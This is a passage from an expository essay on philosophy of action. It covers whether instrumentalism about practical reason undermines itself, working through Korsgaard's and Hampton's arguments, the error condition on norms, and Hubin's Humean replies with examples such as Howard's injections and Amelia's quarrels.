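# Self-undermining arguments against purely instrumental rationality

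## What instrumentalism about practical reason claims

Practical reason is the human capacity to decide by reflection what to do. Almost every philosopher who writes on the subject agrees that it requires something like taking the means to one's ends. For example, someone who has decided to give up smoking should stop buying cigarettes. Instrumentalism is the view that practical reason requires nothing else. On this view, people can reason about how to reach their ends, but no ultimate end, meaning something a person pursues for its own sake, is more rational than any other.

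In the 1990s two American philosophers argued that instrumentalism undermines itself. Christine Korsgaard (2008) argued in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, that practical reason cannot require means unless it also requires some ends. Jean Hampton argued that the requirement to take the means is not itself instrumental. Their opponents are mostly Humeans, who hold that an agent's reasons for action rest on the agent's own desires or values.

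John Broome devised an example of the failure they all want to explain, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) retells. A guest knows that his hotel is on fire. He intends to live and knows he will escape only if he forms the intention to go through the open window. Instead, he sits on the sill, singing happily, until the fire kills him. He has no false belief about the fire or the window, and we can see that he is irrational without first working out what his life is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives a more ordinary example of the same failure. A woman intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do it, but does not intend to get on her bike.

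### The instrumental principle

The guest violates what philosophers call the instrumental principle, which is that one ought to take the means one believes necessary to one's ends.

The ends that matter here are those a person intends, not everything the person wants. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. That person has to neglect the means to one of the two, which is not irrational, since people can have conflicting desires without any fault. But once the person intends to work on the paper, doing nothing about it is a failure, and so is intending to see the film as well.

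The means must be necessary because most ends can be reached in several ways. A traveller who intends to get to Alaska and believes a flight would get her there does nothing wrong by refusing to fly if she plans to go by sea. Even the best means can be optional. Flying may be the best way to get from London to Paris, but a slower route that passes some friends may be the sensible choice.

The principle concerns the means people believe necessary, because they can act only on means they know about. Someone can miss a necessary step they are unaware of without being incoherent, but there is something incoherent about refusing a step they wrongly think necessary. Immanuel Kant's well-known statement of the principle leaves belief out, while Korsgaard is among those who include it.

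Two further cases tighten the principle again. A dentist intends to pull a tooth and believes that she cannot do so without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether she intends the pain or not, but she does need to intend to use her instruments. And a new doctoral student who believes that she will one day have to intend to hand in the final paperwork need not intend it today. What matters is the belief that one must intend the means, and must intend it now. So a person is means-end incoherent when she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. For Broome, in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, anyone in this state is necessarily irrational. (Whether she must then take the means, or may drop the end instead, is a separate dispute.)

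The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz has remarked that, with all these restrictions, people may rarely have the chance to be means-end incoherent. Some philosophers also find the focus too narrow and want a theory that covers desires and merely helpful means. But failure is hardest to deny in the narrow case, so it is a good test of the view that all practical failure is of this general kind.

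### Reasons and coherence

The word "ought" in the principle is ambiguous. It can refer to what a person has reason to do or to what would make her attitudes and actions fit together, and these can differ. Parfit (2001) imagines falsely believing that his hotel is on fire. It may then be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump, although he thinks he does. For Parfit, reasons come from the facts, while the rationality of an act depends on what the agent believes.

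Broome's guest is incoherent. So is a guest who has nothing to live for but intends to live and stays on the sill. A person's combination of attitudes is enough to show that they are incoherent, so people who disagree about whether an end is worth having can agree that it is incoherent to intend it and refuse the means. Kant's examples were a doctor who intends to cure a patient and a poisoner who intends to kill one. Either would make the same mistake if he refused to take a step he believed necessary.

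A short argument for the Humean view moves from coherence to reasons. It is irrational not to intend the means one believes necessary to one's ends, so a person who does not intend them is failing to respond to a reason, and so her reasons come from her ends. Stephen Darwall objected in *Impartial Reason* (1983) that the incoherence is a fault in its own right and implies nothing about what the person has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts his example in its entry on structural rationality. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, but if the argument works, Jo also has a strong reason to use the cleaver, acquired simply by adopting a murderous end.

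That reply seems right. It removes one quick argument for the view that reasons come from desires, though it does not refute the view. It also raises a problem for everyone, because if coherence is one thing and reasons are another, someone can ask what reason there is to be coherent at all. This amounts to asking whether the instrumental principle has rational authority, meaning that agents have reason to comply with it whatever they happen to want. Korsgaard and Hampton both press Humeans on this question.

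### Three claims under one name

Philosophers use "instrumentalism" for at least three claims, and a good deal of the argument depends on which one is in play.

The mildest claim, known as transmission, is that reasons pass from ends to means. If there is reason to light the room, there is reason to flick the switch. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, a defence of the Humean side, calls this thesis "pure instrumentalism" and describes it as uncontroversial. The rough idea is uncontroversial, but the exact principle is not. A professor who ought to review a book can do so only if he accepts the commission, but he procrastinates so much that he would almost certainly never write the review. Many would say he has less reason to accept than a prompt colleague would, in which case the full strength of a reason does not always reach the means. Such puzzles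 concern how much of that strength reaches the means and leave open where the reasons come from.

The desire-based reasons thesis holds that all reasons for action rest ultimately on contingent states of the agent, such as desires or intrinsic values. The thesis is less self-centred than it may sound. As Cullity and Gaut (1997) point out in the introduction to their collection *Ethics and Practical Reason*, a Humean can agree that my reason for helping a man is simply that he needs help. The Humean adds only that the man's need would not be a reason for me if I lacked the relevant desires. The thesis still has consequences that are hard to accept. If a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it, then on a simple desire-based theory he ought to intend to press the button.

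From here on, "instrumentalism" will mean the further claim that the instrumental principle is the only requirement of practical reason. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) presents this view sympathetically, as the claim that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. Way likewise reserves the name for the claim about requirements and insists on separating it from the desire-based view.

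Someone can accept transmission while rejecting both the desire-based reasons thesis and instrumentalism. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* that if an act of mine would relieve your pain, I have a reason to do it whatever my desires. Suppose Ruth accepts this. A stranger is in pain, the tablets are in Ruth's car, and the car key is upstairs. Ruth concludes that she has reason to go upstairs, relying on transmission like anyone else. But she rejects the desire-based reasons thesis, since she thinks she would have a reason to fetch the key even if she cared nothing for the stranger. She also rejects instrumentalism, because she thinks that a person who saw the pain but found no reason in it to help would be open to rational criticism, even if he had taken every means to every end he had.

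The desire-based reasons thesis is also distinct from instrumentalism, though many Humeans hold something like both. According to the thesis, wanting a thing for its own sake gives one a reason to pursue it. That is a claim about where reasons begin, which no principle about means can supply. Hubin admits that the thesis is not an instrumental principle, and the Humean theory he defends combines it with transmission. The thesis exempts only a person's ultimate ends from criticism. If a man's strongest desire is for health and he forms the intention to smoke out of habit, that intention is open to criticism on a desire-based theory.

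Strict instrumentalism has trouble with some ordinary cases, even apart from Korsgaard's and Hampton's arguments. It seems incoherent to intend two things that one believes cannot both be done, or to refuse to intend what one believes one ought to do, and neither is obviously a failure to take the means to one's ends. Many philosophers with instrumentalist sympathies therefore hold a looser view, on which practical rationality consists in coherence among attitudes and actions, and the instrumental principle is one rule among several. This view preserves the claim that matters to instrumentalists, that an ultimate end cannot be irrational when considered by itself.

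Transmission, by contrast, could not be the only principle of practical reason. It yields a reason for the means only where there is already a reason for the end, so on its own it would give nobody a reason to do anything. Way concludes that an instrumentalist cannot adopt it as the basic requirement. A desire-based theory avoids this problem because it has its own account of the reasons for ends.

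Instrumentalism appeals to people partly because it is hard to say what could support a practical conclusion, except that it serves some goal or desire one already has. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), a Harvard dissertation, presents this challenge fairly, though it attacks the view. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) also connect instrumentalism with the thought that science finds no objective values against which to measure people's ends. Judgments about means seem safer, since whether a window leads out of a burning building is a matter of fact. Wallace and Kiesewetter add that this advantage may be illusory, because the principle that one ought to go through the window is also a norm.

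### Kant's imperatives and Hume's doubts

The older vocabulary for this dispute comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A hypothetical imperative commands an action as a means to something else that one wills. For example, "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test" applies only to people with an end that the test would serve. A categorical imperative commands an action whatever one's ends. "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance" applies even to a bystander who has no interest in the person drowning.

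Philippa Foot distinguished two ideas in Kant's notion of a categorical imperative. Such an imperative must apply to everyone, regardless of what they want, and must give everyone a reason to follow it. Rules of etiquette also apply to people regardless of what they want, but someone who does not care about etiquette may have no reason to follow them. An instrumentalist can accept that moral rules apply to everyone in the same way, but denies that they give a reason to a person whose ends they do not serve. The dispute matters so much to moral philosophers because, if instrumentalism is true, a person whose ends are better served by cruelty makes no mistake of reason in being cruel.

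Philosophers usually attribute instrumentalism to David Hume, but he may have held a more radical view. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he confined reason to the discovery of truth and falsehood. He argued that passions and actions represent nothing, so they cannot be true or false and therefore cannot be contrary to reason. This is why he said it is not "contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to ...". On his view, when someone chooses a useless means, the fault lies strictly in the false belief behind the choice. Hampton, Korsgaard, Elijah Millgram, and Cullity and Gaut all read this as scepticism about practical reason as a whole, though Kieran Setiya has objected to the reading. If it is correct, Hume would not have considered the guest on the windowsill irrational, because the guest believed nothing false. Hubin, himself on the Humean side, remarks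 that in the usual terminology "Hume seems not to be a Humean". The arguments that follow target the later Humean view, which accepts that people ought to take the means to their ends. They do not apply to a thorough sceptic, who accepts no requirement of practical reason that they could undermine.

Instrumentalism would undermine itself if its one requirement, the instrumental principle, could bind people only on terms that instrumentalism rejects. Korsgaard argues that on the Humean account of ends nobody can violate the principle, so it cannot guide anyone. Hampton argues that the principle binds people whether or not they want to comply, and that such a norm is not itself instrumental. Her objection would hold even if people violated the principle every day.

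## Korsgaard's argument that a Humean agent cannot fail to take the means

Korsgaard starts from the claim that any reason for action must both motivate and guide. A person must be able to act on it, and also to use it to correct what he would otherwise have done. She thinks neither of the two main traditions can show how the instrumental principle does both. Rationalists, she argues, treat the principle as a requirement of reason but cannot explain how it moves anyone to act. Empiricists, her name for Hume and those who follow him, can explain the motive, but in a way that makes it "impossible to see" how the principle could be a requirement (quoted in the blog post *Korsgaard 03*, 2018).

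Much of the appeal of the empiricist account of motive is its simplicity. The woman who intends to shop for groceries wants food in the house and believes that she must get on her bike to have it. Together, the want and the belief cause her to want to get on the bike, and so she does. Korsgaard summarises the view as "Instrumental thoughts cause motives." She adds that its defenders either find it obvious that the instrumental principle is a norm or think that it need not be one, since people are reliably motivated to take the means to their ends. But if the woman never comes to want to get on the bike and stays on the sofa, the causal account's prediction is wrong, and nothing in the account implies that she has done anything wrong.

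Korsgaard's main argument is that Humeans cannot even add that implication as a separate claim, by saying that someone in the position of the woman on the sofa ought to get on the bike. As Humeans understand ends, she has not failed to take the means to any of hers.

### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. A principle is a norm for people only if it can guide them, and it can guide them only if they could break it.
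2. According to the Humean, a person's end is whatever the person wants most.
3. What a person wants most is whatever the person's conduct, taken together with the person's beliefs, shows it to be.
4. So if someone knowingly passes up a necessary means to something, that thing was not the person's end.
5. So nobody can have an end and fail to take the means he believes necessary to it. Whatever anyone does counts as following the instrumental principle.
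6. So, on the Humean's account, the instrumental principle is not a norm.

Step 4 follows from the two claims before it. Suppose that a man has staying alive as his end and believes that he needs an injection to stay alive, but walks out of the clinic without it, believing that he will die as a result. By premise 3, his walking out shows that he wants whatever it gets him more than he wants to live. By premise 2, staying alive is then not his end, which contradicts what we supposed. The same reasoning works for any end and any means, so observing people could never turn up a counterexample.

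This result is stronger than the claim that people always take the means to their ends. Even if everyone always did so, failure would still be conceivable, and people could take care to avoid it. Korsgaard argues that the Humean view makes failure impossible. Since an instrumentalist thinks that practical reason requires only taking the means, an instrumentalist who accepts premises 2 and 3 is left with no requirements at all. Many readers find this sceptical position in Hume himself, and later Humeans meant to avoid it.

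Hubin illustrates the problem with a principle that nobody can break by citing the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who boasts that even the stars obey him. When the prince asks him to command a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to do so at about twenty to eight that evening. Nobody disobeys him, because he finds out what is going to happen and orders that. His orders have the form of commands but make no difference to what happens. A Humean who infers people's ends from their conduct, and then tells them to serve those ends, would be in the same position.

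Philosophers dispute what premise 1 should require. Hubin thinks a norm can guide someone who could not have violated it, so whether a norm can be broken is the wrong test. But he agrees with Korsgaard that a principle fitted to whatever people do cannot guide them, which is all her argument requires.

Premises 2 and 3 come from Korsgaard's reading of Hume. She takes him to hold that a person's end is what he wants most, and that what he does is the criterion of what he wants most. Hubin doubts this reading. Hume wrote that people sometimes "chuse means insufficient for the design'd end", which seems to allow that a person's end can differ from anything his conduct achieves. But the passage is about people who misjudge causes and effects. Someone who takes a useless means in good faith has not broken a principle about the means he believes necessary, so Hume could accept that such mistakes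 happen and still hold a view on which no one can knowingly refuse the means. The passage does rule out the view that conduct alone reveals a person's ends, which is why premise 3 mentions beliefs.

The argument faces a more serious difficulty when used against contemporary Humeans. Premise 3 is close to the doctrine of revealed preference, which holds that what an agent chooses or would choose determines what the agent prefers. Hubin regards that doctrine as outdated and implausible, and he believes that most Humeans have always had a less behaviourist idea of valuing. If he is right, steps 1 to 6 refute a view that few Humeans hold, and Korsgaard's case depends on what follows when they reject premise 3.

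### Howard and the injections

Korsgaard's own example shows what the Humean loses by keeping premise 3. Howard needs injections to save his life but refuses them because he is afraid of needles. Most people would call this irrational, but they could mean two different things.

People who call Howard irrational for refusing the injections could mean that he ought to care more about the rest of his life than about a few bad moments in a clinic. This criticizes his preferences as imprudent, since prudence supposedly requires giving proper weight to one's own future good. Or they could mean that Howard has staying alive as his end, knows that he will die without the injections, and is letting his fear stop him. He would have broken the instrumental principle only in this second case.

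An instrumentalist cannot charge Howard with imprudence, because that charge presupposes that reason can assess ends. A Humean who accepts premises 2 and 3 cannot make the other charge either, because Howard's refusal shows that staying alive is no longer what he wants most. In lines that *Korsgaard 03* also quotes, Korsgaard writes that such a Humean will have to say that "fear determines what Howard's preferred end is", and that nothing here is irrational, since "reason has nothing to say about what ends we should prefer". Avoiding the needle has become Howard's end, and walking out of the clinic is an effective means to it.

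The same explanation applies to every apparent failure. The woman on the sofa wanted groceries most when she made her plan at breakfast, but by the afternoon she wanted to rest more. If she regrets resting when evening comes, her preferences have changed again, and the new ones do not show that she acted wrongly by her afternoon preferences. On this account, Broome's guest in the burning hotel wanted to sit on the windowsill and sing more than he wanted to live.

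These redescriptions erase the difference between changing one's mind and failing to do what one has decided. Both seem to happen. If the woman had decided at three o'clock that the groceries could wait until tomorrow, she would have given up her end, and staying on the sofa would have been sensible. If she still means to go, knows that she has to leave now, and stays where she is, she is failing to do what she decided. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases. If her conduct determines what her end is, the Humean has to count the second case as a change of mind too.

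Terror is bad for the person who feels it, so a Humean can reply to Korsgaard, with some plausibility, that Howard has sad and unusual preferences and acts sensibly on them. Our sense that he is irrational may also just be disapproval of his imprudence. So the example by itself does not establish that people ever knowingly refuse the means to an end they still have.

The guest is a better example. He gets little out of singing on the sill, and the only evidence that he prefers it to being alive is that he is doing it. Even if he sincerely shouted down to the street that he wanted above all else to live, a Humean who accepts premise 3 would have to conclude that he was mistaken about what he wanted. The supposed preference would then only redescribe his behaviour, not explain it.

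The redescriptions also show why a principle that nobody can break cannot help someone make a decision. To work out in the waiting room what the instrumental principle requires of him, Howard first needs to know what his end is. By premise 3, that depends on what he is about to do. If he stays for the injection, his end was to live, and he will have taken the means to it. If he leaves, his end was to avoid the needle, and he will have taken the means to that. He can be certain in advance that he will comply either way, so the principle doesn't help him decide whether to stay.

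### Two ways to separate ends from conduct

Korsgaard says the problem would go away if the Humean could distinguish a person's ends from what the person actually pursues, because someone could then have an end and not act on it. (Hubin objects to the word "pursues", since people's conduct brings about many things that they are not pursuing.) She sees two ways to draw the distinction, and argues that each takes the Humean beyond instrumentalism by committing him to a requirement that is not about means. Hubin calls this a dilemma within a dilemma. The Humean must either accept that the instrumental principle is trivial or separate ends from conduct, and if he separates them, he must choose between the two ways of doing so.

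One way is to say that a person's ends are the things he has *reason* to want. Howard has more reason to want to live than to want to avoid a needle, so living is his end even as he walks out the door, and he is failing to take the means to it.

This allows for failure, but an instrumentalist can hardly accept it. He might say that Howard's reason to want to live is itself instrumental because, for example, Howard wants to see his daughter grow up and must be alive to do so. But Howard is knowingly throwing away his chance to see that, so we can ask whether it is really one of his ends. If the instrumentalist replies that Howard has reason to want it, the same question arises about that further reason. Eventually the Humean will reach something that Howard wants, or ought to want, for its own sake. To say that Howard has reason to want that thing is to make the kind of judgment about ultimate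 ends that instrumentalists reject. Hubin concedes this and does not try to defend the option.

The other way is psychological. Korsgaard suggests that we might distinguish what a person thinks he wants, or wants "locally", from what he "really wants". Howard locally wants to get away from the needle, but he really wants to live. We could explain "really" without appealing to reasons. Perhaps the real want is the one he has had for decades, the one he still has when he is calm, or the one that concerns something he values in itself. Howard's conduct can then depart from his end, and we can describe the difference using only facts about his mind.

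Korsgaard replies that facts about which of Howard's wants is deeper do not yet imply that he ought to act on it. He wants to stay alive, which requires rolling up his sleeve, and he wants to avoid the needle, which requires leaving. Either action follows the principle that one ought to take the means to what one wants, so that principle cannot settle which want he should act on. Leaving is irrational only if he ought to follow his real want even when he is about to act on the other one. The Humean therefore has to give real wants what Korsgaard calls "some normative force" and accept "something like a requirement of reason" to act on them in the face of temptation, and this is a requirement about which ends to pursue.

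Hubin finds this charge puzzling. In his view, "a person ought to pursue what he really wants" just restates the Humean's instrumental principle, so a Humean who accepts it has not gone beyond the theory. He and Korsgaard both think that Howard can fail to do what he really wants, and that a Humean should say he would then be going wrong. They disagree about whether the instruction to pursue what one really wants is a separate requirement. If an end is by definition what a person really wants, the instruction seems to add nothing to the instruction to take the means to one's ends. Korsgaard thinks the definition cannot make it redundant. One could equally well define an end as what a person locally wants, and the choice between the two definitions decides whether Howard ought to stay or go. It is hard to see how a choice with that consequence could be only a matter of what a word means.

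That favours Korsgaard against a strict instrumentalist. It matters much less to a Humean who openly holds the desire-based reasons thesis as well.

### No required means without norms for ends

Korsgaard draws a general conclusion from the Humean's difficulties. The remaining steps are these.

7. If the instrumental principle is a norm, a person's ends must be distinct from whatever the person goes on to pursue.
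8. If a person's ends are distinct from what he goes on to pursue, they can require him to take means only if he ought to pursue them.
9. So there is a requirement to take the means to one's ends only if there are also norms for ends.

Instrumentalists accept the requirement but deny that there are any such norms, so Korsgaard calls their view incoherent rather than merely incomplete.

The conclusion is a conditional, so someone could accept it without believing in norms for ends, as long as he also gave up the requirement to take the means. Stephen Finlay's *Against All Reason?* defends roughly this kind of scepticism by another route. Finlay proposes that an instrumental norm would have to satisfy two conditions, "reasonable expectation and possible violation", and argues that no version of the norm, Korsgaard's included, satisfies both. He concludes that there is no general instrumental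 norm of reason, only particular requirements that come from particular desires. Steps 1 to 9 rule out keeping the instrumental principle as a requirement of reason while rejecting every other, but they do not rule out a sceptical answer.

Step 8 is the one most open to dispute. Korsgaard reaches it by considering two ways of separating ends from conduct, but she does not show that there are no others. Decision is an obvious candidate for a third. Suppose a man who thinks he ought to give up smoking decides to have a cigarette anyway. He has no matches and believes he must ask a stranger for a light. If he still intends to smoke but will not ask, he seems to be making the same mistake as the guest on the windowsill. Yet he has only decided to smoke. He does not believe he has good reason to, and smoking need not be what he "really wants" in any deep sense.

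Wallace (2001) defends an account along these lines. He argues that there is no general reason why people could not commit themselves to ends they do not really endorse, and he tries to explain the force of the instrumental principle on that basis. If he succeeds, a person's end can differ from what he goes on to do, and he can be required to take the means to it, although no norm supports the end itself. To answer Wallace, Korsgaard would have to show that deciding on an end already involves treating it as something one ought to pursue. She does think this, but her argument against the Humean does not establish it. It is part of her positive theory, in which the instrumental principle gets its authority from the agent's own autonomy.

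That argument also does not identify any end that people ought to have. In the abstract of the original chapter, Korsgaard speaks of principles directing us to adopt "certain ends", and in the abstract of the 2008 reprint, of "required ends", which suggests ends that everybody must have. But a Humean who takes the psychological way out is committed only to the norm that people ought to pursue what they really want. Under this norm, Howard ought to stay alive, and Kant's poisoner ought to kill his victim if that is what he really wants. It is a norm for ends, so it satisfies step 9, but it picks out different ends for different people and rules out none of them for its content. Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that there is an end every rational agent must share.

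## Whether a norm must be possible to violate

Korsgaard's first premise is that a principle is a norm for people only if they could break it. Philosophers call this the error condition, and Finlay's demand for "possible violation" is a version of it. Fix's *The Error Condition* compares it with the more familiar "ought implies can", the condition that a principle is a norm for someone only if she can comply with it. A rule against being in two places at once would meet the familiar condition but fail the error condition, because no one could break it.

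The usual argument for the error condition, which says that a norm must be possible to violate, starts from a contrast between norms and laws of nature. If a piece of fruit fell faster than a formula for gravity allows, the formula would be false. But American traffic law is still in force when someone breaks it by driving down Route 66 on the left. It is natural to conclude from this contrast that a principle nobody could violate only describes what happens.

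The contrast does not establish that conclusion. It shows only that if someone departed from a norm, the fault would lie with the person, and this can be true even of a norm that nobody is able to depart from. Suppose a state set a speed limit of 2,000 miles an hour. The law would be pointless, but it would still be a law, and anyone who somehow drove at 2,100 would break it.

A Michigan dissertation, *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), argues that in ethics the condition rests instead on what P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. It suggests that a similar approach could work for practical reason. But nobody resents Broome's guest for staying on the windowsill, so the approach would need a different attitude there, and it isn't obvious which one.

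### Three readings of the condition

Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, distinguished three things that the condition might mean. From weakest to strongest, a principle is a norm for an agent only if:

1. there is some kind of action that would violate the principle if the agent did it (the logical reading);
2. there is such an action and the agent could do it, for whatever reason (the weak imperatival reading);
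3. the agent could do it through a genuinely practical error, meaning one that does not derive from a mistake in her theoretical reasoning (the strong imperatival reading).

Fix takes the logical reading to require only that some possible agent could go wrong, even if this one cannot.

*Practical Reasons and Mistakes of Practical Rationality* (Sobel 2007) discusses an example from Bernard Williams that shows what the strong reading leaves out. A man who wants a gin and tonic drinks petrol and tonic because he believes the petrol is gin. He acts against his own end, but only because of a false belief. In J. L. Austin's example, by contrast, someone hears the order "Right turn" and turns left, although he was paying attention and knows his right from his left. His mistake is a basic practical error, and so is the guest's failure to go through the window.

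Korsgaard accepts the strong reading. In a passage Fix quotes, she writes that we can conceive of a perfectly rational will as guided by reason only if we conceive of it as "capable of resisting reason". She also claims that Humeans cannot offer guidance that people might fail to follow, which Sobel calls "fairly obviously mistaken". A Humean can tell Williams's drinker that he has reason to put down the glass, and the man may drink anyway. But Sobel finds it plausible that an adequate theory must allow for people who know the facts and still go wrong.

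Korsgaard's argument requires much less than she believes. The instrumental principle concerns the means people *believe* necessary, so Williams's drinker does not violate it. If a person's conduct and beliefs together determine his end, as her premises 2 and 3 imply, then anything Howard did in the clinic would have served the end he turned out to have, and we cannot name any action that would have violated the principle. On this account of ends, the principle therefore fails even the logical reading of the requirement that a norm be possible to violate, so anyone who accepts any of the three readings should agree that it is not a norm.

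Korsgaard would need the strong reading only against a Humean who reworded the principle to concern the means that are in fact necessary. People can break that principle through ignorance, as the drinker does, so it passes the two weaker tests. To exclude it, she would have to insist that people must also be able to break it while knowing the facts.

### A will that never goes wrong

Both imperatival readings have trouble with perfectly rational agents. Kant contrasted the human will with a holy will. As Fix and Pendlebury explain in *The Rational Faculty of Desire*, reason inevitably determines a holy will, so it cannot go astray. Kant thought that imperatives have no place for such a will, because it already does what they would command, but that the same practical laws hold for it. If he was right, the possibility of disobedience is a condition on commands, not on every standard of conduct.

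Lavin describes a woman whose will reliably produces only correct actions, although she might have turned out otherwise. He argues that error is not a real possibility for her. If she, just as she is, would go wrong in some circumstances, then she would have avoided them only by luck, and her record would be an accident. Lavin directs this argument against the strong reading, but Fix points out that it would equally defeat the weak one, because an agent who errs through a false belief still acts incorrectly.

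The imperatival readings have a strange implication for this woman. Suppose she had trained herself for years to carry out her decisions. The instrumental principle would stop applying to her once she had learned to follow it without fail. The logical reading avoids this result, because she would still violate the principle if she intended to shop, believed that she had to get on her bike now, and did not intend to get on it.

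Fix replies that even a perfectly rational human being can err. He imagines someone with every relevant skill building a huge sandcastle farther up the beach than the sea has ever reached. An undersea volcano that nobody knew about erupts, and the wave washes the castle away before it is finished. The builder has failed at what she was doing, though nothing was wrong with her skill or planning. According to Fix, human action always depends on the world in this way. That does not make its successes accidental, any more than breathing is an accident because it depends on oxygen.

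This seems right about sandcastles, but it does not help with the form of the instrumental principle at issue here, which concerns intentions. The builder intended every means she believed necessary, so a wave cannot make her incoherent. Fix has in mind a principle that requires taking means that are in fact sufficient, and outside forces can keep an agent from satisfying that. An outside force could make her violate the principle about intentions only by stopping her from intending a means she believes necessary while she still intends the end. If a blow to the head did that, we would hardly call the result her error. So Lavin's objection stands in the case of this principle, which a perfectly rational agent seems to be subject to but unable to break.

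### Hubin's cases and the king's orders

Hubin offers two counterexamples involving ordinary people. The first is a participant in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which experimenters told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Suppose the participant refuses because he thinks it wrong to harm innocent people. The shocks are not real, so he could not have harmed the stranger even by pressing the button. The norm against harming innocent people therefore guides him even though he is unable to violate it.

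In the other case, a listener at a colloquium wrongly believes that the speaker's proof contains a fallacy. He says nothing because he thinks it is bad manners to expose a guest's fallacies in public. Since the proof contains no fallacy, exposing a fallacy in it is logically impossible, but the norm against doing so still explains why he keeps quiet.

These cases refute the claim that a norm can guide someone only when that person could break it. They do not refute the logical reading, because giving a real shock to a stranger would violate one norm and exposing a real fallacy would violate the other. Both men understand what a violation would be and mistakenly think they could commit one. But if Howard accepts the Humean account of his ends, he can think of nothing he might do in the clinic that would count as a violation.

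More of the story about the king in *The Little Prince* helps show why Hubin looks for something other than the possibility of violation. The king sensibly starts from the idea that one should demand of people only what they can do. He says that if he ordered a general to fly from flower to flower like a butterfly and the general failed, the fault would be his own. But in practice he demands only what people *will* do. When the prince yawns, the king forbids it. The prince says he cannot help it, so the king orders him to yawn, but now the prince is too frightened to yawn. The king finally orders him to "sometimes yawn and sometimes not", which the prince could hardly fail to do.

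The order for the sunset is different, because we can easily describe how the sun could have disobeyed it, by staying up. The order still had no authority, since the king had looked up the time in an almanac before he gave it. So even a command that could in principle be disobeyed may fail to be a norm.

Hubin argues that the king's commands have the wrong direction of fit. Philosophers often use this phrase to distinguish beliefs, which are supposed to change to match the world, from desires, which are supposed to change the world to match them. A norm should be like a desire, because people are supposed to adjust their conduct to it. The king instead adjusts his commands to the conduct he expects.

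This diagnosis also gives the right result for the perfectly rational woman. She never breaks the instrumental principle, and she does what it requires because it requires it, but nobody worked out those requirements by predicting what she would do.

### Error and the capacity to act

Lavin has a further objection to the imperatival readings, and it threatens Korsgaard's own theory. As a constitutivist, Korsgaard thinks the norms of action follow from what it is to be an agent or to act. On this view, the capacity to act is partly a capacity to follow certain principles. But if an agent must also be able to violate a norm for it to apply, the capacity to act seems to be partly a capacity to violate those same principles. We can then no longer derive a commitment "simply to follow" them from the nature of agency, since it supports following them no more than violating them.

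Fix develops the objection by supposing that complying and violating are two separate things agents do. If an agent has a separate capacity for each, she needs some principle to tell her which to use. But she can comply with that principle or violate it too, so the same question comes up again. In effect, she is instructed to do a thing or not do it, and nobody can break that instruction. If instead she has a single capacity that consists in both complying and violating, she is instructed to do the thing and also not do it, which nobody can follow. She has no norms in either case. Fix thinks the logical reading has the same problem, because violation on that reading is still something an agent does, even if only a possible agent.

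Fix solves this by denying that violating a principle is a second activity. Anyone who can walk can also trip, while a rock or a goldfish can do neither. But tripping is something that can happen to walkers because they walk, not a further skill they have, and we could not understand what it is without first understanding walking. Fix quotes Gilbert Ryle's remark that misspelling is "not another competence but a liability". In the same way, the capacity to act can be a capacity to take the means to one's ends, and the possibility of failing to take them comes with it. Fix therefore restates the error condition so that it no longer concerns what an agent can do. A principle is a norm for someone only if a basic practical error can *happen* when that person acts.

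This answers Lavin's objection about capacities well, though the earlier problem about perfect rationality remains. It also fits the errors Korsgaard describes, in which terror paralyses people or depression leaves them inert. Howard's fear of the needle is one such error. The guest on the windowsill fits less easily, because he is singing happily and nothing seems to be interfering with him. Fix leaves deliberate violation for a separate account, which he thinks would have to build on this one.

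### How much of the premise survives

Korsgaard's premise is too strong if it means that each person must be able to break every norm that applies to her. A more defensible premise is that a norm cannot simply require whatever people do. Some conduct must count as a violation, even if no one is capable of it.

The weaker premise is enough for her argument against the Humean who holds premises 2 and 3. If Howard's conduct determines what his end is, it also determines what the instrumental principle requires of him, just as the almanac determined what the king would order.

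But the weaker premise does not rule out every Humean view. Suppose that people's ends are lasting states of mind, distinct from their conduct, and that a psychological law ensures that people always take the means they believe necessary. On the strong reading, the instrumental principle could not be a norm for these people. On the logical reading it could, because staying on the sofa while still intending to shop would violate it, even though nobody ever does this. A single such case would refute the psychological law but not the norm. Korsgaard could reply that the norm does not guide these people if the law moves them to act whether or not they recognize any requirement. That is a fair challenge, but it concerns how they come to comply, which the fact that they never fail does not settle. A Humean who holds this view must also explain what makes something a person's end, if it is not the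 person's conduct.

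## Telling a person's ends from what the person does

Hubin suggests that a person's ends are the states of affairs she values in themselves. He distinguishes them from her pursuits, which are whatever she sets out to bring about, and from her conduct, which is what she does. If her ends can differ from her pursuits and conduct, Korsgaard's third premise is false, and a Humean can tell people that they are going wrong. Hubin argues that they can differ, using three versions of a story about Amelia, who has an overbearing mother.

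### Amelia and her mother

At first, Amelia keeps saying things that start quarrels. She says them intentionally, and anyone who knows the family could predict the result, but she isn't trying to quarrel and would much rather not. A Humean can therefore tell her that she has reason to keep quiet. Hubin accepts that some people who behave like this may unconsciously want the fight, but he only needs there to be some who do not.

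Whether Amelia also violates the instrumental principle depends on what she believes. If the remarks slip out before she sees where they will lead, she has only misjudged their effects. But if she intends to have a peaceful lunch, knows that this requires keeping quiet about her mother's new curtains, and brings them up anyway, she is means-end incoherent. Someone who inferred her ends from her conduct would have to conclude that she cared more about mentioning the curtains than about a peaceful lunch.

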